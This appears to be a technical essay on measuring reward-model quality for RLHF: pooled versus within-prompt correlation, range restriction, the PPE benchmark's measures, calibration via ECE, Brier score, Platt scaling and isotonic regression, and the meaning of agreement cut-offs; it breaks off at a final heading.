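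Group-based reinforcement learning also depends on agreement within prompts. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used example, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes differences in average score between prompts. For prompt 1, GRPO would push the policy hardest towards B, which people rated second worst, and hardest away from C, which they rated second best.

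It is possible to work out how much of a pooled correlation comes from each level. Split the variation in scores and in human ratings into a part between prompts and a part within them. Then

r_pooled = √(b_s × b_h) × r_between + √(w_s × w_h) × r_within

where b_s and b_h are the shares of variance between prompts for the scores and the ratings, and w_s and w_h are the shares within prompts. If both shares within prompts are small, even a reward model with no ability to order responses to the same prompt can have a high pooled correlation.

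*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a real case in which GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The reference scores were released with the data and are themselves only a proxy for human judgment. GPT-5's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but the correlation within prompts was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the formula, agreement within prompts therefore contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

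Landesberg also found that choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have given. Ties were part of the problem, since GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs.

When Landesberg instead asked GPT-5 which response was better in each of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for the amount of computation used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring responses separately.

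The pooled correlation can also be too low. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that on HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variation in human ratings but 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores. The first term of the formula is then close to zero, and the variation in scores between prompts acts as noise. The pooled correlation would be only about 60% to 80% of the correlation within prompts, so a developer choosing a reward model for best-of-N could reject a good one.

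One common way to calculate agreement within prompts is to compute a correlation for each prompt and take the average. This gives every prompt equal weight, but the correlation is undefined for prompts where all the ratings or all the scores are the same. Another common way is to subtract each prompt's average rating and average score from its ratings and scores, then compute a single correlation across all prompts. This gives more weight to prompts whose responses differ a lot in rating or score.

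### Putting different prompts on one scale

A method can greatly improve agreement across prompts without changing agreement within each prompt. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for document ranking, the task of ordering documents by relevance to a search query. A query and its documents correspond closely to a prompt and its responses, though the paper's results are not about chatbot answers.

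The method starts with a tournament in which a language model repeatedly scores small groups of documents for the same query. A Bradley-Terry model turns the resulting preferences into one score per document. Like the scores from reward models trained on pairs, these scores are not comparable across queries.

The language model then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answers the query. The questions are the same for every query, so the answers show which queries have more relevant documents. From these answers, the researchers estimate two numbers for each query, a and b, and calculate

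new score = a + b × tournament score

where b is always positive. They call this step calibration, here in the loose sense of putting scores on a common scale.

To test the result, 46 people graded documents without seeing the scores. The researchers averaged the grades and the scores for each query, and the Spearman correlation between these averages rose from 0.538 before the adjustment to 0.795 after it. When they pooled individual documents from all queries, the correlation rose from 0.64–0.69 to 0.75–0.83, depending on the test collection. This kind of rescaling preserves the order of documents within each query.

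The adjustment helps when applying one relevance threshold to every query, but makes no difference when choosing the best document for a single query. Landesberg found a similar pattern with chatbot responses. Rescaling the scores of five language-model judges with an order-preserving curve raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average, but had almost no effect on best-of-4 selection. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a shared set of questions could also put scores for different chatbot prompts on one scale, though they did not test this.

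### How the range of quality affects correlation

Correlation also depends on how much the responses in the sample differ in quality. A good answer is easier to tell from a terrible one than from another good one, so a sample that mixes responses from weak and strong models makes a reward model look better than it is.

The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Suppose a reward model's score rises in a straight line with quality, plus random error, and choose units in which the variance of the scores is 1. If the correlation is r, differences in quality account for r² of this variance and error for the other 1 − r². Now take a new sample in which the standard deviation of quality is k times as large. The part due to quality becomes r²k², the part due to error stays the same, and the new correlation is

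r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

If the spread of quality halves (k = 0.5), a correlation of r = 0.75 falls to 0.49. If the spread doubles (k = 2), the correlation rises from 0.75 to 0.91. The reward model and the size of its errors are the same in all three cases.

Psychologists call the first case range restriction. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives the example of Austrian medical schools, which admit students solely on an entrance exam. Later performance is known only for admitted students, who all have high exam scores, so the correlation between exam scores and performance is lower than it would be among all applicants. R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* gives the standard correction, known as Thorndike Case 2, which has the same form as the formula above. *Direct Selection* calls the opposite case, where k is greater than 1, range enhancement.

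The enhancement was large in Landesberg's data. Each prompt also had a deliberately unhelpful response, which the main analysis left out. Including it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, which by the formula corresponds to a spread of quality about 2.7 times as large. Accuracy on pairs without ties also rose, from 68% to 88%, because GPT-5 judged 98% of the pairs that included an unhelpful response correctly, while its accuracy on pairs of the other four responses was unchanged.

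Range restriction also helps explain why correlations within prompts are often low. In the same data, only 19% of the variance in reference scores was within prompts, so the within-prompt standard deviation was about 44% of the overall one. With r at 0.47 and k at 0.44, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.23, close to the 0.27 that Landesberg observed. The low correlation therefore does not mean that GPT-5 was unusually bad at comparing answers to the same prompt, but it is still the relevant figure for best-of-N, which has to work with these small differences.

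The formula is only a rough guide for reward models, since their errors may be larger at some quality levels than at others. It is better to measure agreement directly, on responses that are as close to one another in quality as those the reward model will compare. When a sample includes both weak and strong policies, the developer should report results for each policy separately, along with the standard deviation of the human ratings.

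### The measures in the PPE benchmark

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that reports several of these measures together. Its human-preference part contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena. In each vote, a person compared how two of 20 chatbots answered the same prompt.

Accuracy is the share of votes, excluding ties, in which the reward model agrees with the person. In the paper's experiment, accuracy predicted training results better than the other measures did.

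Three other measures concern whole chatbots. Frick and colleagues use the reward model's preferences to rank the 20 chatbots and compare this ranking with the human one using Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. They also calculate each chatbot's win rate against each of the others, once from the reward model's choices and once from people's votes, and find the Pearson correlation between the two sets of win rates.

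The last three measures, from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, take uncertainty into account. Separability is the share of chatbot pairs that the test separates, meaning that their confidence intervals do not overlap. Confidence agreement gives each pair 1 point if the test and the human votes both separate the chatbots and agree on the better one, −1 if both separate them but disagree, and 0 if either does not separate them. These scores are then averaged over all pairs.

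The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probability that one chatbot ranks above another, so lower is better. If the prediction favours the right chatbot, a probability of 60% scores 0.16 and a probability of 90% scores 0.01. If it favours the wrong one, the scores are 0.36 and 0.81.

Li and colleagues proposed these measures because rank correlation can hide large differences in precision. They compared two automatic benchmarks that rank chatbots, MT-Bench and their own Arena-Hard-Auto. Both had a Spearman correlation of about 0.9 with the human ranking of 20 chatbots, but MT-Bench clearly separated only 23% of chatbot pairs, while Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87%.

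The PPE results for two reward models and a baseline that favours longer responses show how far the measures can diverge. All figures except the Brier score are percentages, with correlations multiplied by 100.

| Measure | Athene-RM-70B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Longer-response baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6 | 56.6 | 59.8 |
| Spearman's rho, chatbot ranking | 93.2 | 95.5 | 33.5 |
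| Kendall's tau, chatbot ranking | 82.1 | 84.2 | 29.5 |
| Pearson's r, win rates | 80.7 | 70.0 | 32.0 |
| Separability | 84.7 | 69.5 | 76.3 |
| Confidence agreement | 93.9 | 87.9 | 35.6 |
| Brier score | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Skywork's model has the highest rank correlations of the three but the lowest accuracy. It agrees with individual voters only slightly more often than chance, but each chatbot appears in about 1,600 votes, so most of the model's errors cancel out. The longer-response baseline agrees with voters more often, but its errors do not cancel out because it consistently favours chatbots that write long responses. The baseline also has higher separability, because this measure increases with clear differences between chatbots even when they are ranked in the wrong order.

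Even PPE's accuracy on human votes does not fully measure how well a reward model will work in best-of-N or reinforcement learning, where it compares responses from the same policy. The two responses in each vote come from different chatbots and may differ more in quality or style than two responses from one policy. PPE has a separate test with 32 responses from one model to each prompt, but it covers only tasks where a program can check the answer.

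## Checking and correcting predicted preference probabilities

Accuracy and rank correlation depend on the order of scores, not the distance between them. Checking calibration in the strict sense means testing those distances, which matter when developers act on the predicted probability itself, for example by sending pairs near 50% to human raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score from a Bradley-Terry model has no meaning as a probability, so the check starts from the gaps between scores.

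### A worked example with five bins

Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference pairs with one human vote each and no ties. For each pair, the developer subtracts the lower score from the higher one and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the gap to a probability between 50% and 100%. The developer then sorts the pairs by probability into five bins, each ten percentage points wide, and counts how often people preferred the higher-scored response in each bin.

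| Score gap | Pairs | Average predicted probability | Observed preference for the higher-scored response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.41 | 100 | 55% | 52% | 3 points |
| 0.41 to 0.85 | 150 | 65% | 58% | 7 points |
| 0.85 to 1.39 | 200 | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| 1.39 to 2.20 | 250 | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Over 2.20 | 300 | 95% | 81% | 14 points |

A reliability diagram plots the observed preference against the predicted probability. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Here all five points lie below it, so the model is overconfident. In the 2022 check described earlier, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used an early version of this diagram, with the Bradley-Terry curve in place of the diagonal.

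Some diagrams cover the whole range from 0% to 100%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts every pair twice, once in each order, because a 95% prediction for A is also a 5% prediction for B. The left half of the diagram therefore mirrors the right half and adds no information. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the preferred item always comes second in the data, and the diagrams show only half the range. With data stored this way, a tester can mistakenly compute the probability of the preferred item for every pair, which makes the observed frequency 100% in every bin, whatever the model predicts.

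Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed_b − predicted_b|

where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and N is the total. In the example, this gives 0.10 × 3 + 0.15 × 7 + 0.20 × 12 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.30 × 14, or 11.7 percentage points.

The Brier score, the average squared error that PPE uses for chatbot rankings, needs no bins when applied to individual pairs. The outcome counts as 1 if the person preferred the higher-scored response and 0 if not. If every pair has exactly its bin's average prediction, the Brier score in the example is 0.222. It splits into two parts:

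Brier score = average of (predicted − observed)² + average of observed × (1 − observed)

Miscalibration accounts for only 0.015 of the Brier score. The other 0.207 reflects disagreement among people and the model's failure to separate clear pairs from contested ones, and it would remain even if every prediction matched its bin's observed frequency. A Brier score alone is therefore a poor measure of calibration, but unlike ECE, it penalises a model whose predictions carry no information.

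### How bins and sample size distort ECE

Calibration errors can cancel out within a wide bin. Suppose a model predicts 60% for half the pairs and 80% for the rest, and people prefer the higher-scored response 70% of the time in both groups. With a single bin, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 70%, so ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each group, ECE is 10 points. Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it.

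Small samples inflate ECE because the formula uses absolute differences, so random errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the expected absolute difference in a bin is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the predicted probability and n is the number of pairs in the bin. For 100 pairs at 75%, that is 3.5 percentage points. The next table shows the approximate ECE of a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly from 50% to 100%.

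| Pairs | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0 points | 7.0 points | 9.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |

An ECE of 5% is therefore strong evidence of miscalibration when measured on 10,000 pairs, but no evidence of it on 200. Two ECEs are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of pairs and the same bins. To find the noise level for a particular test set, a developer can simulate votes from the model's own probabilities many times and compute the ECE each time. If the real ECE falls within the simulated range, the data are consistent with perfect calibration.

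### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling corrects the probabilities with a fitted curve:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × gap + b)))

The developer chooses the a and b that best predict human votes on held-out pairs, which should not appear in the reward model's training data or the final test. A value of a below 1 shrinks the gaps and corrects overconfidence, and a value above 1 stretches them. In the example, a = 0.5 and b = 0 would turn the five predictions into 53%, 58%, 63%, 70% and 81%, almost exactly the observed frequencies.

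For preference pairs, b should normally be zero. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the gap, and the two probabilities have to add up to 100%, which happens only if b = 0. If the responses appear in random order and the fitted b still clearly differs from zero, raters may favour one position.

Some testers instead fit the curve to the size of the gap and predict whether the model's choice is correct. Then b is free to vary, which makes ECE easy to lower. Setting a to zero gives every pair the same probability, and b can make this equal the model's overall accuracy, 68.3% in the example.

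| Predictions | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original gaps | 11.7 points | 0.222 |
| Gaps halved | 0.4 points | 0.207 |
| 68.3% for every pair | 0 | 0.217 |

The constant prediction has the best ECE even though it ignores the size of the gap. Halving the gaps is the better correction, but only the Brier score shows this, so any ECE measured after fitting is best read alongside a Brier score.

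Isotonic regression assumes only that a larger gap never means a lower probability, whereas Platt scaling assumes an S-shaped curve. It sorts the pairs by gap and averages neighbouring groups whose observed frequencies are out of order. If four equal groups with increasing gaps have observed frequencies of 55%, 65%, 61% and 80%, the fitted values are 55%, 63%, 63% and 80%. Isotonic regression can correct a model that is accurate for small gaps but overconfident for large ones. However, it needs more data than Platt scaling because it can fit noise in small groups.

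The two methods also differ in whether the correction can become a new reward. Platt scaling with b = 0 is the same as multiplying every score by a, but an isotonic curve usually has no equivalent change to the scores. Suppose the curve assigns 60% to a gap of 1 and 80% to a gap of 2. If A scores 1 above B, and B scores 1 above C, the Bradley-Terry formula combines the two 60% predictions into 69% for A over C, but the curve gives 80%. No set of scores for A, B and C produces all three probabilities under that formula. The corrected probabilities are therefore useful for deciding which pairs to trust, but they cannot directly replace the scores in training.

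### Published measurements

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages in real chatbot conversations into levels of satisfaction. They trained reward models on 186,000 of the resulting examples, without preference pairs. The models' scores run from 1 to 4 and do not come from the Bradley-Terry formula, so they need a fitted curve to convert them into pair probabilities. The researchers fitted the curve's parameters, a and b, on half of RM-Bench Normal, part of a benchmark that tests whether reward models detect subtle differences in content, and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half.

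That is a good result, but noise alone would produce an ECE of about this size with 1,000 pairs and ten bins. An older reward model, ArmoRM, had an ECE of 8.81%. This comparison is fair only if ArmoRM had its own fitted a and b, since its scores may be on a different scale. The benchmark also labels one answer in each pair as better instead of giving the share of human votes, so the 2.76% measures how well calibrated the model's confidence is in picking that answer.

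Accuracy was higher when the gap between scores was larger. It was 87% on the roughly half of pairs where the scores differed by more than 0.2, and it kept rising as the threshold increased. Peng and colleagues suggest passing pairs with smaller gaps to a stronger model or a person.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds probabilities into the reward model itself. Its model, called OPRM, gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, taken from the language model's probabilities for those digits. The chance that A beats B is then

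P(A > B) = Σ p_A(s) × P(B's rating is below s)

summed over the ratings s. This formula leaves room for ties. If both responses have equal probabilities for all nine ratings, each beats the other with a probability of 44%, and the remaining 11% is the chance of equal ratings. A tester comparing these numbers with votes that exclude ties would have to share out that 11% first.

The paper's ECE figures, however, concern the quality of single responses. The researchers grouped the ratings into bad (1–3), normal (4–6) and good (7–9), and compared the predictions with quality labels for RewardBench responses that GPT-4o and people had verified.

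| 32-billion-parameter model | ECE on quality levels | Pairwise accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen-2.5) | 26.7% | not given |
| OPRM | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| OPRM trained with quality labels | 5.2% | 88.9% |

The last model had an advantage because its training data included labels for the same three quality levels. Its ECE was half that of plain OPRM, but it ordered slightly fewer pairs correctly, so a model can be better calibrated on one question while ordering worse on another.

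*RewardUQ* reports calibration results for models trained on pairs, without a fitted correction. It trained several kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench. For the two base models examined in detail, ECE was below 10% with every method. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, and it was slightly overconfident on pairs where its predictions were further from 50%. *RewardUQ* also tested upper and lower bounds on each probability and found errors below 1%. This test is much easier to pass, because an upper bound counts as wrong only when the observed frequency exceeds it, so a very wide interval almost never fails.

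Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench 2 with a four-response version of the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each response a probability of being the best. They pooled the predictions for all four responses and used ten bins of equal width. Models with lower ECE tended to be more accurate. This is partly arithmetic, because if two overconfident models are equally confident, the more accurate one has the smaller difference between confidence and accuracy. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers. The researchers suggest that quality in these categories varies by degrees, so confidence can follow it, whereas one small slip can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong.

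### When the test data change

Fitting the curve on one half of a benchmark and testing it on the other half checks whether it overfit the first half. Because both halves come from the same distribution, the test cannot show whether the curve is accurate on data from other distributions.

Suppose half the pairs in a test set are about code and half about fiction. Suppose also that when the score gap is 1, people prefer the higher-scored answer 90% of the time for code and 56% for fiction. A curve fitted to the mixture assigns 73% to both. Its ECE is zero because 73% is the correct average, but it is wrong by 17 points on every pair. If users later ask only for fiction, ECE rises to 17 points, although neither the reward model nor the curve has changed.

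*RewardUQ* includes a modest test of whether calibration transfers between datasets. The researchers preferred settings with an ECE of at most 5% on UltraFeedback, then tested on RewardBench, where they report only that ECE stayed below 10%. That is reassuring for two collections of English chatbot answers, but a low ECE on either would not establish calibration in another language or in the upper tail of scores.

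A developer should repeat the calibration check on responses from the current policy and draw a separate reliability diagram for each important slice. Platt scaling has only one or two parameters, so refitting it takes far fewer new votes than retraining the reward model. But if the slices need very different values of the scaling factor a, a single correction will fail on some of them, and the developer has to fit a separate correction for each slice or improve the model.

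### Rescaling, best-of-N and training

Best-of-N uses only the order of scores, so a transformation that preserves their strict order cannot change its choice. Platt scaling with a positive coefficient a will therefore not improve best-of-N, even if it greatly lowers ECE. A stepwise transformation can create ties, but the original scores can break these ties.

Training that uses the size of the reward is different. For the objective with a KL penalty, the best policy produces each response with a probability proportional to

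(probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β)

If three responses are equally likely under the starting model and have rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the best policy with β = 1 chooses the top response 98% of the time. Replacing the rewards with evenly spaced ones of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 keeps the order the same but reduces this figure to 45%. Lowering β would raise it, but no value of β restores the original proportions among all three responses. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, cancels the effect of multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor, but not the effect of changing their relative spacing.

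Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) deliberately use this freedom in *InfAlign*. They replace each response's score with the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. They call this a "calibrated reward", though it is a rank within the prompt and not a probability of human preference. To show why it is needed, they used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, then plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts, the points were far from a straight diagonal, by amounts that varied between prompts. They conclude that reward models are typically miscalibrated.

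Converting scores to ranks does not make them calibrated in the strict sense. If 100 responses to a prompt are almost equally good, a strictly calibrated model should give them nearly equal scores, but their ranks will still be spread from 0 to 1. Ranking removes differences in scale between prompts, but also the information that some choices hardly matter. The ranks are also estimates. With 100 sampled responses per prompt, the bound in the paper guarantees only that they are within 0.14 of the true values, with 95% confidence.

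The change still helped in training. Balashankar and colleagues transformed the ranks again with an exponential function that stretches differences near the top, because best-of-N discards most lower-ranked responses. With best-of-4, the trained policy's win rate over the starting model was up to 3% higher than with the best competing method on helpfulness, and up to 8% higher on summaries. A larger language model judged the wins and agreed with human preference labels about 77% of the time, so these gains are less certain than if people had judged the outputs.

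### Correcting favouritism towards particular chatbots

Platt scaling treats a given gap in the same way whichever chatbots wrote the two responses. It therefore cannot correct a reward model that overrates one chatbot's style. *CHARM* addresses this problem by adding an offset Δ to the scores of the overrated chatbot. It picks the offset that makes

average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_O + Δ − s_R)))

equal to the win rate implied by the two chatbots' Chatbot Arena ratings, where s_O is the score of the overrated chatbot's answer and s_R is the score of a reference chatbot's answer to the same prompt.

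For example, a chatbot rated 70 Elo points below the reference should win about 40% of comparisons. If a reward model gives it an 80% chance of winning on every prompt, each reward gap is 1.39, and an offset of −1.79 lowers the probability to 40%. The offset can reverse the order of answers from different chatbots, which Platt scaling with a positive slope a never does. But because the offset is the same for every answer from one chatbot, it cannot alone change which of that chatbot's answers best-of-N selects.

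*CHARM* also trains reward models on the adjusted results. The researchers collected answers to 20,000 prompts from GPT-4o-mini and from Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small chatbot that reward models scored above much stronger chatbots. They labelled the answer with the higher adjusted score as the preferred one and continued training five reward models on these labels. Average accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 0.74 points. The most biased model gained 1.6 points, while the least biased lost 0.3. Training on labels from unadjusted scores made almost no difference, so the adjustment accounts for most of the gains.

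No person judged these 20,000 pairs. The Arena ratings determine how often each chatbot should win, but the reward model's scores still determine which of that chatbot's answers win. The ratings also come from prompts that Arena users wrote. If the small chatbot does relatively better on the training set's prompts than on those, the offset will penalise it for answers that people would prefer.

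## What level of agreement counts as good

After measuring agreement, a developer has to decide whether it is high enough. Researchers often borrow a cut-off from another field, such as 0.5 for a "strong" correlation or 0.8 for reliable labels. These cut-offs come from work on sample sizes, medical diagnoses and hand-labelled texts, so they are little help in judging whether a reward model is fit for a particular use.

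### Where the familiar cut-offs come from

The usual labels for correlations come from psychology. Cohen, in *A Power Primer* (1992), calls a correlation of 0.10 small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large. He offered these values to help researchers choose a sample size before they know how strong an effect is. He meant a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye, and says he set the values "subjectively". By his tables, a study needs only 28 cases for an 80% chance of showing that a correlation of 0.50 is not zero, but 783 cases if the correlation is 0.10. A "large" correlation in this sense is easy to tell from zero, which is a very low standard for a reward model.

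Research on reward models still uses 0.50 as a mark of quality. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to judge videos of robots at work. In *TrustRoboReward*, they treat a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with human judgments as the "conventional strong-correlation threshold". On 1,000 test cases, their smaller model reached 0.42 when it rated items one at a time and 0.55 when it compared two. An earlier model, RoboReward, reached 0.38 and 0.49. Only 0.55 counts as strong by this standard, although the 95% confidence interval around 0.49 runs from about 0.44 to 0.54, which includes the threshold.

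Comparing results directly is more useful. The researchers used each reward model to optimise the generation of robot videos, and a panel of three annotators preferred the new model's results in about 69% of 68 comparisons. The interval around that figure is also wide, at 57% to 79%, but it excludes an even split.

The usual labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They call agreement slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. They chose these labels to keep their wording consistent in a single example, in which two neurologists sorted patient records into four categories, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed on 64 of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 33 of 69 from New Orleans, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, both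 "fair".

Landis and Koch describe their divisions as "clearly arbitrary". The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints them beside a version by Altman, who calls the lowest band "poor" instead of "slight" and the 0.61–0.80 band "good" instead of "substantial". It also points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how the judgments are used.

Krippendorff's alpha has two well-known cut-offs. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff's advice from 2004 that researchers customarily require at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit even for tentative conclusions. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), trace the 0.8 rule to Krippendorff's 1980 book on content analysis, a field in which researchers label texts by hand and look for correlations between the labels.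 Krippendorff had observed that these correlations tended to be insignificant when the labels' reliability was below 0.8.

Reidsma and Carletta simulated a different use of labels, training a model on them. They generated 3,000 examples with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human errors, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the examples. They then tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

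When the errors were random, the network was more accurate against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, even when human agreement was low. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so its accuracy against the corrupted labels was misleadingly high when agreement was low. If the inputs were only weakly related to the correct labels, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

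An agreement cut-off of 0.8 can be too strict for some preference data and too lenient for other data. The unfiltered votes in HelpSteer2 had a weighted kappa of 0.39, but a reward model can still learn what most people prefer despite that much random disagreement. Raters who all favour long answers may agree very well and teach the model to favour them too. Reidsma and Carletta advise looking for patterns in the disagreements. For preference pairs, a developer could check whether some raters choose the longer response much more often than others.

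### Converting between correlation, accuracy and kappa

These labels also contradict one another, which becomes clear on a common scale. If human ratings and reward-model scores have a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that the model orders a random pair of responses correctly is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If human ratings and model scores are jointly normal with correlation r, the differences in rating and in score between two random responses also have correlation r. After rescaling, these differences can be written as u and r × u + √(1 − r²) × v, where u and v are independent standard normal variables. If (u, v) is a point on a plane, every direction from the centre is equally likely. Each difference changes sign across a line through the centre, and the two lines meet at an angle of arccos(r). The model orders the responses wrongly when the differences have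 opposite signs, which happens in two opposite wedges between the lines, each with angle arccos(r). For r = 0.5, each wedge is 60°, so together they cover 120° of the 360° and the model is wrong a third of the time.

When raters and the reward model choose between two responses in random order, without ties, chance agreement is 50%. Kappa and Kendall's tau then both equal twice the accuracy minus 1.

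| Pearson's r | Pairwise accuracy | Kappa on pairs, or Kendall's tau | Landis and Koch's label for that kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60% | 0.19 | Slight |
| 0.50 | 67% | 0.33 | Fair |
| 0.70 | 75% | 0.49 | Moderate |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.59 | Moderate |
| 0.90 | 86% | 0.71 | Substantial |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.80 | Substantial |

A correlation of 0.50 is large by Cohen's standards but only "fair" agreement by Landis and Koch's. Cohen's labels for correlations also don't match his labels for proportions. A reward model with a correlation of 0.50 has an accuracy of 67%, and for a proportion compared with 50%, he calls 65% medium and 75% large.

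The same correlation can also mean different levels of agreement, depending on the type of judgment. A Spearman correlation of 0.55 corresponds to ordering about 69% of pairs correctly for ratings of single items, and to 77.5% agreement for win-or-lose verdicts split evenly between the two sides. *TrustRoboReward* holds its ratings and comparisons to the same threshold of 0.50, which is therefore misleading.

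Converting a correlation to pairwise accuracy is approximate for real data, and the result applies only to pairs drawn from the same pool as the correlation. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5's pooled correlation of 0.47 converts to 66% accuracy on pairs drawn from the whole collection. Its within-prompt correlation of 0.27 converts to 59% on pairs of responses to the same prompt.

The human ceiling determines which of these levels are attainable. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which put the ceiling between 73% and 84%. Under the normal model, it is about 80%. By the formula above, 73% agreement implies a correlation of 0.65 between two labelers' underlying opinions. A perfect predictor would correlate with one labeler at √0.65, or 0.81, which converts to 80% agreement. No reward model could therefore reach 90% accuracy against single votes like these, though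 90% might be a modest requirement where one answer in each pair is verifiably wrong.

### Ranking systems with a weak judge

Instead of applying a fixed cut-off, researchers can work out how much agreement a task needs. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) did this for the task of ranking AI systems in *Characterizing the Confidence of Large Language Model-Based Automatic Evaluation Metrics*. They simulated rankings by automatic judges and found that even a judge whose scores have a low correlation with human judgments can produce a confident ranking, given hundreds of test items. Modest increases in the number of items made up for a lower correlation. Their estimates agreed with results on RoSE, a dataset of text summaries.

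A simple calculation shows why this works. Suppose system A's answers are better than system B's by 0.3 standard deviations on average, and each system answers n separate prompts. If the judge's correlation with quality is r, the expected gap between the two average scores is 0.3 × r standard deviations, with a random error of about √(2/n). For a 95% chance of ranking A first, the gap has to be 1.645 times the error, which gives

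n = 60 / r²

A perfect judge needs 60 prompts per system. A judge with a correlation of 0.8 needs 94, one with 0.5 needs about 240, and one with 0.3 needs about 670. All of these sample sizes are practical for an automatic judge.

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors do not favour either system. With r = 0.5, A's better answers raise its average score by 0.15 standard deviations. If the judge also raises B's score by 0.2 standard deviations for its style, B will rank first, and adding prompts will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

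In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored answers from 18 leading language models with two reward models. One was an internal model from Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, and the other was the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The researchers tested both on pairs of answers where a human voter had picked a winner. They also ranked the 18 language models by reward score alone and compared these rankings with Arena's public leaderboards.

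| Domain | Pairs | Accuracy, Arena's model | Accuracy, Skywork | Rank correlation, Arena's model | Rank correlation, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Other expert topics | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% | not given | not given |

Accuracy ranges from 57% to 88%. It varies across domains by 16 points for Arena's model and 13.5 points for Skywork, so a single figure for either model would depend heavily on the mix of prompts. The samples are also small. Skywork's 57.3% on coding has a 95% interval from 50% to 64%, so it may be hardly better than guessing. A developer with a cut-off of 70% would accept Skywork only for mathematics, and even there the interval, 62% to 78%, extends below the cut-off.

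A reward model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it ranks chatbots, so developers need to check the ranking itself. On other expert topics, the two reward models differ by only 6 points in accuracy, but one nearly reproduces the public ranking while the other's ranking barely resembles it. In the PPE benchmark, an older Skywork model ranked chatbots almost exactly as people did despite its low accuracy. Arena's model may have had an advantage because the leaderboards come from Arena's own voters.

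Li and colleagues relied less on reward scores by fitting a single ranking to both these scores and the language models' results on benchmarks with known answers. With scores from Skywork, the weaker reward model, the rank correlations with the public leaderboards rose to 0.79 for coding, 0.69 for mathematics and 0.66 for other expert topics. The benchmark results alone gave 0.76, 0.68 and 0.70, so Skywork's scores added little for coding and mathematics and slightly lowered the correlation for other expert topics.

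### Comparing the judge with one more person

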